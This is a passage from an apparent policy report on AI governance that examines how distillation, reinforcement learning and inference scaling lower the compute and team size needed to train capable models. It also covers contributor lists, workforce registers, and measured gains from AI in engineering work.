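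These teams were small. The s1 paper has ten authors, but its contributions note lists specific tasks for only five, two of whom took part in every task but one. The two VibeThinker papers have ten and nine authors. Author counts are only a rough guide to the smallest team that could do this work, and all three teams relied on models, software and data that many other people had built.

### Distilling a stronger model

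DeepSeek tested distillation on a larger scale when it released R1, its open reasoning model, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company collected about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned open models from Alibaba and Meta on them, in two or three passes. Roughly 600,000 of the examples were problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the correct ones. The other examples covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks.

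The examples averaged 5,355 tokens (the units of text that models read and write), for a total of 4.3 billion. By the usual formula, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. This would cost roughly $3,500 to $5,000 on rented H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed. DeepSeek used another 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, to create the fine-tuning data.

Epoch AI compares R1 with the models that DeepSeek distilled into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family:

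| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The performance lost in distillation depends heavily on the test. On MATH, a set of easier competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model is nearly as good as R1. On AIME, the smallest model scores almost two-thirds lower than R1.

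Better training can reduce that loss, however. VibeThinker-1.5B started from the same base model as DeepSeek's smallest distilled model and scored 80.3 percent on AIME, compared with 28.9 percent for the distilled model. The difference on GPQA Diamond was much smaller, 46.7 against 33.8 percent, and both models were far below R1. The better method made up for small size in contest mathematics but not in scientific knowledge. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning with checkable results fits into few parameters, while broad factual knowledge needs many. The scores fit that hypothesis, though differences in the training data could also explain part of the pattern.

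Small models can also be harder to train. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), plain fine-tuning on reasoning traces left a 3-billion-parameter model repeating itself, sometimes endlessly. Its developers largely solved this by training it to match a larger model's probabilities for each possible next token, instead of only copying finished text. Anyone with the larger model's weights can do this easily, but a customer who receives only its text can't.

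For a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth. People comparing answers preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse at recalling facts. An agreement that covers one narrow skill should therefore allow for a larger saving than one that covers general ability.

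### What large-scale reinforcement learning requires

The same methods reduce costs for leading developers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods let a model match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the newer methods, spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training would give similar overall performance. This would explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks even though it probably took less compute to train.

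The factor of ten is rough, varies between benchmarks, and covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, since the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Reinforcement learning needs many experiments because small changes in the settings can spoil a run. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports that post-training took about nine days. The developers ran each stage several times to find good settings, partly because the theory is less developed than for pre-training. DeepSeek trained R1 and a preliminary version on 512 H800 chips for about 280 hours, after trying the method on a smaller model. It reports a total cost of $294,000, which includes the fine-tuning data but not the earlier trials.

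A developer also needs environments, which are tasks the model can practice on and be scored on. Epoch AI argues that distillation alone can't produce strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks, so even companies that copy others' models will have to build environments and do reinforcement learning themselves. VibeThinker shows that a small team can do this cheaply when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. It is much weaker evidence about skills such as planning a laboratory procedure, where a check may take weeks and require an expert. For those skills, even the smallest workable team probably needs people who understand the subject as well as people who can train models.

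### Spending more compute on each answer

One person can have a finished model reason for longer or answer the same question many times, but the gain depends on how someone else trained the model. DeepSeek found that taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. GPT-4o wasn't trained to reason at length. Taking the most common answer raised R1's score from 79.8 to 86.7 percent.

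The gains also level off. In the s1 experiment, they had flattened out by the sixth added "Wait", and adding it too often could trap the model in repetition. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and found that longer reasoning does not make up for missing facts. VibeThinker-3B gained less than three points on GPQA Diamond from a method that makes 32 attempts at each question and has the model check the main claims in each.

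*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by five (10^0.7). By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much compute on each answer. Ord warns that many techniques stop helping long before that, and that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable solutions or many steps.

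Unlike a training run, this cost returns with every use. Ord writes the total compute for a model over its lifetime roughly as

*C* ≈ *ND* + *C*_post-training + *dNI*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens in the training data, *d* the number of answers and *I* the number of tokens per answer. For a model at GPT-4's level, Ord uses *N* = 10^12, *D* = 10^13 and *I* = 10^3. Use then overtakes pre-training only after ten billion answers.

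Whether extra inference compute is a cheap route depends on how many answers someone needs. Under Ord's rule, making up for a tenfold shortfall in pre-training compute takes about 27 times the usual inference compute. If an ordinary answer costs one cent (an invented figure), a thousand improved answers cost $270 instead of $10, and 100 million cost $27 million instead of $1 million. A group seeking help with one difficult design could easily pay the extra $260, while one trying to attack millions of computers might find it cheaper to obtain a better model.

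### Who paid for the rest

The lowest training figures exclude almost all the compute behind the result. If Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 18 trillion tokens it used for the Qwen2.5 family, pre-training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning that model to produce s1 took at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth as much. For R1, DeepSeek reports a cost of $294,000 for the stages after the base model. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the base model itself cost an estimated $5.576 million to train, excluding earlier research, so the later stages account for about 5 percent of the combined cost.

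Distillation can even leave the total training compute almost unchanged. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, hardly more than the pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model into which DeepSeek distilled it. DeepSeek saved compute because it could download Alibaba's model for free, but this didn't show that R1's abilities could have come from a much smaller total. Estimates of catch-up progress that leave out the compute used to train a teacher can mix savings from reusing existing models with reductions in total compute.

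Under an agreement with a fixed capability threshold, the saving matters regardless of its source. If the best open model is just below the threshold and a few thousand dollars of post-training would take it across, the capable workforce includes nearly everyone who could do the work of the s1 or VibeThinker teams. If every available model is far below the threshold, the workforce includes only people who could also pre-train a large model and obtain the compute. A company could move the world from the second situation to the first in a day by publishing its model's weights, even if skills and chip prices stayed the same. It couldn't undo this by withdrawing the model later, because people would keep copies.

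Access through an interface is easier to withdraw. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could keep their strongest models to themselves or choose their customers. They could also look for customers who collect outputs in bulk. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch AI says that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. But 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and Muennighoff and colleagues collected answers to only 59,000 questions and used 1,000 of them. A provider would struggle to distinguish collection on this smaller scale from ordinary heavy use, although it could hide the model's reasoning from customers.

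Published traces weaken even that control, because a newcomer who uses them never has to contact the teacher's owner. Muennighoff and colleagues released their examples, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a later version, s1.1, that uses traces from R1 instead of Gemini. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists several other public collections and notes that fine-tuning smaller models on them can give competitive results without reinforcement learning.

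An inspectorate would have to update its estimate of the capable workforce whenever a company releases a strong model or someone publishes a useful set of traces. An estimate based on a yearly rate of algorithmic progress would miss the timing of the resulting jumps in that workforce. Registering the people who decide on releases, and who have access to unreleased weights, may do more to limit the workforce's growth than registering everyone who knows how to fine-tune.

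### Inference scaling and governance

Ord concludes that scaling up inference could weaken compute thresholds, because a model below the threshold may perform like one above it. Counting inference compute as well would make the rule depend partly on how someone uses a model. As a possible fix, Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, for instance 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. By the estimate above, that would cover s1, but it would almost certainly not cover VibeThinker-3B, because a model with 3 billion parameters would have to train on more than 55 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP.

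*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the debate since then and finds broad agreement that training thresholds remain useful as a first filter but can't be the only control. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But this finding assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that users have limited ability. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state running its own models, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. Controls at cloud companies also become less effective once people run models on their own hardware.

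Ord expects inference scaling to make open or stolen weights less dangerous, since whoever holds them must still pay for each use. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) is more worried about open models. Puri used benchmark results for over 5,000 open models to track how many parameters a model needs to reach a given average score on six tests. For a score of 35 percent, that number fell about tenfold in a year. Training compute did not necessarily fall as much, because developers can train smaller models on more text. Puri acknowledges that some developers may have trained their models to do well on the tests.

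Puri then estimated the computing needed for campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and fake images, basing their size on real cases. Ten V100 chips, available second-hand for thousands of dollars, would provide more than the highest estimates for all of them. Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough, but concedes that nobody has fully proved this.

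The disagreement with Ord is partly about how much inference compute a capability needs. A 40,000-token answer from VibeThinker-1.5B takes about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP, less than half a second's work for an A100 at its peak speed, though real systems generate text much less efficiently. The cost of inference would hardly deter anyone for whom such a model is good enough. It would be a larger obstacle where a capability needs a very large model, extensive scientific knowledge or millions of long answers.

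Thresholds low enough to catch small models would also catch ordinary work. Puri found that predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system, for example, takes more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. A list of people able to run or adapt a small model would also be too broad, because it would include a large share of the world's programmers. Puri instead considers testing models for dangerous abilities, building defenses, and guarding the materials and data that an attack requires. Compute limits would still help against threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance.

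Monitoring people may be more useful if developers use inference compute inside training. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new version to reach the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeats. DeepMind used such a cycle for AlphaGo Zero, which after three days of training won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. Ord is unsure whether the cycle would work as well for language models. If it did, a laboratory could make large advances without releasing anything, and its employees would be among the few people able to tell an inspector about them.

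## Team size and specialist roles at different training scales

Teams of about ten can post-train a small model because someone else has already trained the base model. An actor without a suitable base model must also pre-train one, and the number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the run. One person has trained a model with about 10^21 FLOP. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, named 43 people for a run of about 10^24 FLOP, and the leading laboratories name hundreds or thousands. These lists are poor evidence of the smallest team that could do the work. The tasks those people did are more informative, because they show which jobs disappear when a fixed capability needs fewer chips.

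### From one server to 512 chips

A training project of any size needs someone to collect and clean text, choose the model's design, write or adapt the code, keep the chips running, and test the result. Vergnes could train a 3.8-billion-parameter model alone because the run took 43 hours on one rented server. The cloud company looked after the hardware, and starting again after a mistake would have cost at most another $998.

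SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run about a thousand times larger. The company had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days and designed the model to fit that budget. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token, and was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. SK Telecom credits 20 people for data, 18 for the model, two for computing infrastructure and three for business.

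Data took so many people partly because the company had about twice as much text as it could train on. Its staff trained a small classifier to imitate a larger model's judgments and used it to score documents for educational value and difficulty. People still had to decide what counted as good text in each field. They set a separate cutoff for each subject, relaxed it where useful knowledge was rare, and saved the hardest text for the later stages.

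Design choices also become harder to reverse as training runs grow. SK Telecom tested a new component on a 20-billion-parameter model, then accepted about 5 percent slower training in the full model in exchange for a steadier run. Someone training on one server can skip such precautions and restart if the run goes wrong.

A model of this size also doesn't fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, and training needs several times that much memory, while a B200 holds less than 0.2 terabytes. Engineers have to spread the model over many chips, which exchange results at every step. This constrains the model's design. SK Telecom gave each layer 256 expert subnetworks partly because that number is easy to divide among chips.

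### Failures, forecasts and parallel teams

Hardware failures grow from a rare nuisance into a full-time job. If a chip runs for *M* hours on average before it fails, and any failure stops the whole run, then

expected interruptions = number of chips × hours / *M*.

Suppose *M* is five years, or 43,800 hours, an invented figure. Vergnes's run would have had less than a 1 percent chance of an interruption. SK Telecom's run of 860,000 chip-hours would have had about 20 interruptions, or one every three or four days, which a couple of engineers could probably handle. A run on 10,000 chips for five weeks would stop about 190 times, or every four to five hours. Its developer would need software that restarts the run automatically, people on call at night, and specialists who can tell a broken chip from a programming error.

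OpenAI's engineers described these problems in April 2025, in a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5's training with CEO Sam Altman. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, notes that quote the recording, reports that failures were frequent early on because the chips were of a new generation, and became much rarer later. The engineers also had to spread training over several clusters. They began preparing about a year before the run, and the people designing the model worked closely with those designing the computing system for the last six to nine months before it began.

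One bug shows why experience matters. It crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps. When the engineers voted on the most likely cause, the correct explanation got the fewest votes. The cause was an error in how PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, performed a simple summation, and fixing it also solved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

A one-server project does not need specialists in cluster networking or fault tolerance. It has little need for people who forecast how a large run will behave from a series of small ones, because the team can do the full run directly. It also seldom needs engineers to write low-level chip software, because existing libraries are fast enough. At large scale, a small loss of speed wastes millions of dollars. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes custom software that lets chips compute and communicate at the same time, and other software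 that guarantees identical results when someone repeats a calculation. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model with about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly six times as much as A.X K2.

Post-training needs more people for a different reason. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, instruction following and other fields. It fine-tuned each one on examples, applied reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. Each field needs its own data, tests and rules for rewarding good answers. Tasks that involve using software also need sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a model can practice safely. The number of people needed depends more on how many skills the model should have than on how much compute the developer uses, so using less compute doesn't necessarily mean needing fewer people.

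### Contributor lists and training compute

Scher and colleagues collected the number of people that each of six developers named for a leading model: 470 for GPT-5, 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. The table adds smaller and newer models. Most compute figures are estimates based on the developers' published model sizes and token counts.

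| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, at GPT-2's level | 2026 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 2 |
| Vergnes's 3.8B model | 2026 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1 |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 43 |
| A.X K1 | 2026 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 60 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 168 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 199 |
| Qwen3, largest model | 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 177 |
| Llama 3, largest model | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 559 |
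| GPT-5 | 2025 | Undisclosed | 470 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | Undisclosed | 1,135 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | Undisclosed | More than 3,000 |

Larger runs clearly tend to list more people. But among the five models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the number of people listed varies almost fivefold, even though compute varies less than threefold. At that scale, the number seems to depend more on the company than on the size of the run.

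The jump between the two Gemini models is equally hard to interpret. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) credits over 3,000 people across Google, including operations staff. The increase may reflect a much larger project, broader criteria for credit, or both.

### Why the lists both overcount and undercount

Some of the people on these lists did not work on training. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (Abadji, Abdin and colleagues, 2026) includes 12 people from the company's "Partnerships & Delivery" group. *Orca* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) credits two people for brand management and nine outside experts as consultants. The South Korean company Upstage named 39 core contributors to its Solar Open 2 model and 13 others, 11 of whom are listed with university affiliations in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

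Adding up the people in each role can inflate the total further, because one person may fill several roles. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 people for pre-training data, 17 for intermediate-stage data, and 30 for post-training data. Those 58 entries cover only 35 different people, seven of whom worked on all three. An inspector who assumed that each role needs its own specialist would overestimate the minimum team by about two-thirds.

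Some reports list their contributors inconsistently. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight core contributors to a programming model. Its author list and contributor list are on the same page but don't match, and one of the contributors is "IQuest Coder", the name of the model.

The people a list omits, such as the data-center staff whom Baker and colleagues mention, are harder to see. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes those who train frontier models as the tip of a much larger pyramid of skilled workers, most of whom run finished models for users and keep data centers operating. A list also omits outsiders whose work the developer reused, such as the programmers who wrote PyTorch.

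The count of 43 may also omit earlier employees. SK Telecom built A.X K2 with the data-processing system it had developed for A.X K1. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 core contributors and 35 others, so between 60 and 103 people contributed to the two models, depending on how much the lists overlap. The count of 43 is therefore too low for a company starting from nothing, though it may be too high for one that wants to use as few people as possible.

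The names of people who have left may be the most useful part of these lists for inspectors. Ten of the 60 contributors to A.X K1 had changed affiliation by the time the company published its report. Poolside also marks former employees, as does *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). A register of current staff only would miss all these people, who know how to do the work and may now be using that knowledge elsewhere.

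### Five to ten people to retrain GPT-4

In the April 2025 discussion, Altman recalled that GPT-4.5 had taken "hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Business Insider reported that number for GPT-4, but the quotation in Deciphr AI's notes refers to GPT-4.5. The engineers thought five to ten people from OpenAI could now retrain GPT-4.

The estimate applies to employees who already have the company's training code, its cleaned data, a working cluster with staff to maintain it, and a record of which settings worked. It therefore doesn't show that nearly every university department with enough compute could build a model at GPT-4's level. It was also an informal guess rather than the result of an attempt.

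A.X K2 is a rough test of what an outside team needs. It matches or exceeds strong open models from 2026 in mathematics, so it is almost certainly better at mathematics than the original GPT-4. Its developers had none of OpenAI's code or data, but they found substitutes for much of it. Their English text came mainly from Nemotron-CC, a public dataset from Nvidia. They used stronger open models to write some of the training data, and they adopted a DeepSeek method that reduces the compute needed to process long texts.

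SK Telecom's experience therefore suggests that a few dozen people outside OpenAI could reach roughly GPT-4's level by 2026, at least in mathematics. This is an upper limit on the number of people needed, since the company had no reason to use the smallest possible team. It is also several times more than five to ten, probably in part because of what OpenAI's employees would inherit.

SK Telecom's second attempt shows a smaller effect. The company named 28 percent fewer people for A.X K2 than for A.X K1, used slightly less compute, and improved some benchmark scores by more than 30 percentage points. It may have changed whom it credits, so the drop is only weak evidence that repeating a project takes fewer people. A.X K2 was also a new and better model, and retraining A.X K1 would have been easier than building it.

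Tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and struggle to write down, is the hardest thing for outsiders to replace. OpenAI's engineers compared watching the noisy measurements from a run to "reading tea leaves". They had to decide whether an odd curve meant that something was broken, and they estimated that about half of their serious alarms were false. Stopping a run at every false alarm wastes weeks of compute, but ignoring a real one may ruin the model.

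Tacit knowledge matters less when training runs are cheap and most when an organization can afford only one. A beginner with one server can make the same mistake ten times in a week and learn from it, and nanochat's script already contains most of the decisions that once required judgment. Code can also preserve some tacit knowledge, because a well-tested training system contains solutions to past problems. The figure of five to ten people is therefore a reason to worry about former employees who take such a system with them, or a government that steals one, more than about newcomers in general.

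### Fewer than 150 people to lead a frontier run

In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (August 2025), Heath asked David Luan how many people could plan and carry out the training of a frontier model. Luan, who then headed an Amazon AI laboratory, had led research and engineering at OpenAI during the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget. Perhaps another 500 would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of those 150, he said, for a total of fewer than 1,000.

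Luan's estimate is one person's impression, with no stated method. It is compatible with the GPT-4 estimate because OpenAI's engineers estimated how many people one project would need to repeat something they had already done, whereas Luan estimated how many people in the world could lead a project that nobody has done before. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI much higher, in the thousands or tens of thousands, but most of them contribute to such projects without being able to lead one.

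If Luan is right, the supply of experienced leaders limits the number of frontier projects. Luan suggests surrounding junior researchers with "a couple" of people who have learned from earlier runs. 150 such people could lead 75 projects with two on each, but only 15 with ten on each.

Luan also argues that adding people soon stops helping. Programmers can divide a word processor into parts that they build almost independently, but a model is a single product, so a choice in pre-training can change what works in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or making the model run fast. Luan therefore prefers ten excellent people to 100 average ones and expects the best-funded projects to limit their team sizes. Luan was recruiting for a small laboratory at the time, so this view calls for some caution. The long lists at Google and Meta are still consistent with it, because most of the people on them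 may support a much smaller core team.

The group of leaders can grow quickly. Some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, according to Luan, and researchers from physics or quantitative finance can become useful very fast. Experience also loses value when methods change. Luan says the move to reasoning models let DeepSeek catch up without repeating every step the leaders had taken. An inspectorate that registered the 150 leaders of 2025 would need to revise the list within a few years, even if none of them changed jobs.

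If an agreement successfully restricted research, fewer people would gain experience with new frontier training runs, but existing know-how would stay useful for longer because methods would change more slowly. The people who led the last large runs before the agreement would therefore remain important to monitor for many years.

### The minimum team at a fixed capability and at the frontier

The interruption formula shows how lower compute requirements can eliminate whole jobs. Suppose reaching a capability takes 10,000 chips running for five weeks, and the compute requirement then falls threefold a year. After five years, 41 chips of the same kind could finish the work in the same time. At the assumed failure rate, the expected number of interruptions would fall from about 190 to less than one. The developer could rent six servers and leave hardware maintenance to a cloud company.

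At the laboratory experiments' slower rate of 1.6-fold a year, the run would still need about 950 chips and stop about 18 times. That is close to the figure for A.X K2, so the developer would probably still want one or two infrastructure engineers.

The teams needed for data work, post-training and evaluation shrink less reliably. A newcomer can reuse other people's data, recipes and models, and AI agents may take over part of the remaining work. But where no program can check the answers, even the smallest team may still need subject experts, however cheap compute becomes.

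Once compute is cheap, wages give developers a reason to hire fewer people. Vergnes paid about $2.90 an hour for each B200 chip. At that price, SK Telecom's 70 days would have cost about $2.5 million. If each of its 43 people cost $150,000 for a year's work (an invented figure), their pay would come to about $6.5 million. Halving the compute would save $1.25 million, while halving the team would save more than $3 million.

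At the frontier, the same progress doesn't shrink the team, because the leaders use it to attempt something harder. They move to new chips, which fail more often at first, and to runs too large for one cluster, and they have to find methods that nobody has tried. The description of Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's research chief, mentions a 500-person laboratory and about 300 research projects. An actor trying to reach an old capability can skip nearly all of those projects and use the methods from the few that worked.

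Luan describes a frontier laboratory's job as building a factory that keeps producing better models, rather than training one model. That requires permanent staff for each part of the process, whereas a group that wants a single model at a known level of capability can disband when it has finished. Its members might spend only a few months on the project, which would make it hard to find through annual interviews or employment records. If each person has a 1 percent chance of disclosing the project, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one does is about 35 percent for a team the size of A.X K2's and 99 percent for one the size of GPT-5's.

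The smaller team also needs less rare skills. Few engineers have kept a training run going on 10,000 chips, but many can rent six servers and adapt published code. As the compute needed for a fixed capability falls from the first scale to the second, the minimum team shrinks and the number of people able to do the work grows. A register of people with experience of very large runs could cover most of those able to reach the capability at the start, but only a small fraction a few years later.

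## Measurements of AI systems doing engineering work

Falling compute requirements remove some jobs from a project that aims at a fixed capability, mainly those of engineers who keep thousands of chips running. AI tools could remove others. They might let the same team do more, let a smaller team do the same work, or let people without the usual skills join a team. A team that gets more done is no harder for inspectors to find or interview, but a smaller team leaves them fewer people to question, and newcomers give them more people to watch. Measurements from 2026 are good evidence that teams get more done, but they are only indirect evidence about smaller teams and cover hardly any newcomers.

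### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

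AI probably caused only part of that rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at April 2026 levels of use. Two other statistical methods gave an average effect of adopting AI of only 14 to 18 percent, with neither result significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The developers also chose how heavily to use AI, and the most productive may have used it most. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra output was not just the same work cut into smaller pieces.

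The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, which implies that the number of people contributing code rose by nearly half, so the company did not use the gain to shrink its team. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent as AI reviewers took over. The share of pull requests that the company later reversed stayed flat, so by that crude measure the lighter human review did no obvious harm.

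Adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by 12 percent in older ones, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. A newcomer building a training system would mostly write new code, so the higher figure may be more relevant. But the company studied sells customer-support software, and its engineers were not training large models.

### Engineers who build OpenAI's coding tool

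Epoch AI studied people closer to AI development, the 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged pull request, took the middle estimate, and added up the hours for each contributor on each working day.

| Quarter | Working days in the data | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours |
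|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No one could do 24 hours of work by hand in a day. The share of days with at least that much estimated work rose from 2 to 8 percent in a year, but the 2 percent was only two days out of 101. The rise from 1 percent in late 2025 to 8 percent is more reliable. Even in the last quarter, three in four days contained less than 12 hours of estimated work.

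Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates of the hours was 2.5 times the lowest. The analysis left out the other 450 or so accounts that contributed code, so it can't show whether Codex helped less experienced people contribute.

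### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Faster coding does not necessarily mean faster AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work by a small team, which examined the company's data on model performance, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

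METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls from about 2 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Performance data are still better evidence than asking employees how much faster they work. METR (2026) had earlier criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

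By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The following month, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The report and Kavukcuoglu could both be right if AI was offsetting other things that had become harder, or if much had changed in a few weeks. His remark, made in an interview about new products, is also weaker evidence than a safety report.

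The 88 percent figure is not the share of engineers DeepMind still needs, and could overstate it. An engineer who gives brief directions to ten AI agents is involved in all their changes but may have replaced several colleagues. METR's estimate could instead understate the staff a company needs, because a company can improve its models twice as fast without being able to keep its old pace with half the staff.

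### Weaker research judgment

AI systems can work for a long time toward a clear goal. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an AI system worked for 19 days without human intervention on one task in MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, at a cost of $2,600. The best model at the time solved 56 percent of the benchmark's tasks.

Work that takes planning or judgment seems harder for AI systems. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica cautions that the findings may not extend to more complex work. In Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), a researcher named Hall describes having an AI agent update an old paper with new data. A graduate student who audited the result found missing data and coding errors, and Hall concluded that the agent needed close supervision by someone with PhD-level expertise. Benoit Schillings of Google DeepMind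 argues in *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind* (2026) that AI has made writing code comparatively easy, while software architecture, planning and understanding large codebases remain difficult.

These weaknesses would matter a great deal in a large training run, where engineers have to judge from noisy measurements whether something has gone wrong. They matter less to a newcomer trying to reach a capability others have already reached, because someone following a published recipe can skip most of the planning and compare the model's scores with known results.

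### From faster work to smaller teams

Suppose AI speeds up a share *q* of a project's work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged. A team of *m* people could then shrink to

*m* × (*q*/*s* + 1 − *q*).

SK Telecom named 43 people for A.X K2. If AI made half of their work three times faster (invented figures), 29 people could do the whole job. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would need 22. If each person on a secret project had a 1 percent chance of disclosing it, the chance of at least one disclosure would be about 25 percent with 29 people, compared with 35 percent with 43.

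The formula assumes that people can take over each other's remaining work. A team with one chip specialist and one biologist can't always drop either because both are less busy. But a smaller team also spends less time on coordination, which the formula ignores. To measure the minimum team size directly, researchers would have to give the same training project to teams of different sizes, all with the same AI tools, and see which finished. None of the studies above did this, so the reduction in team size is inferred from faster work. Newer models have come out since the data on the software company and Codex ended in April and June 2026, so the gains may now be larger.

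### Can less skilled people join a team?

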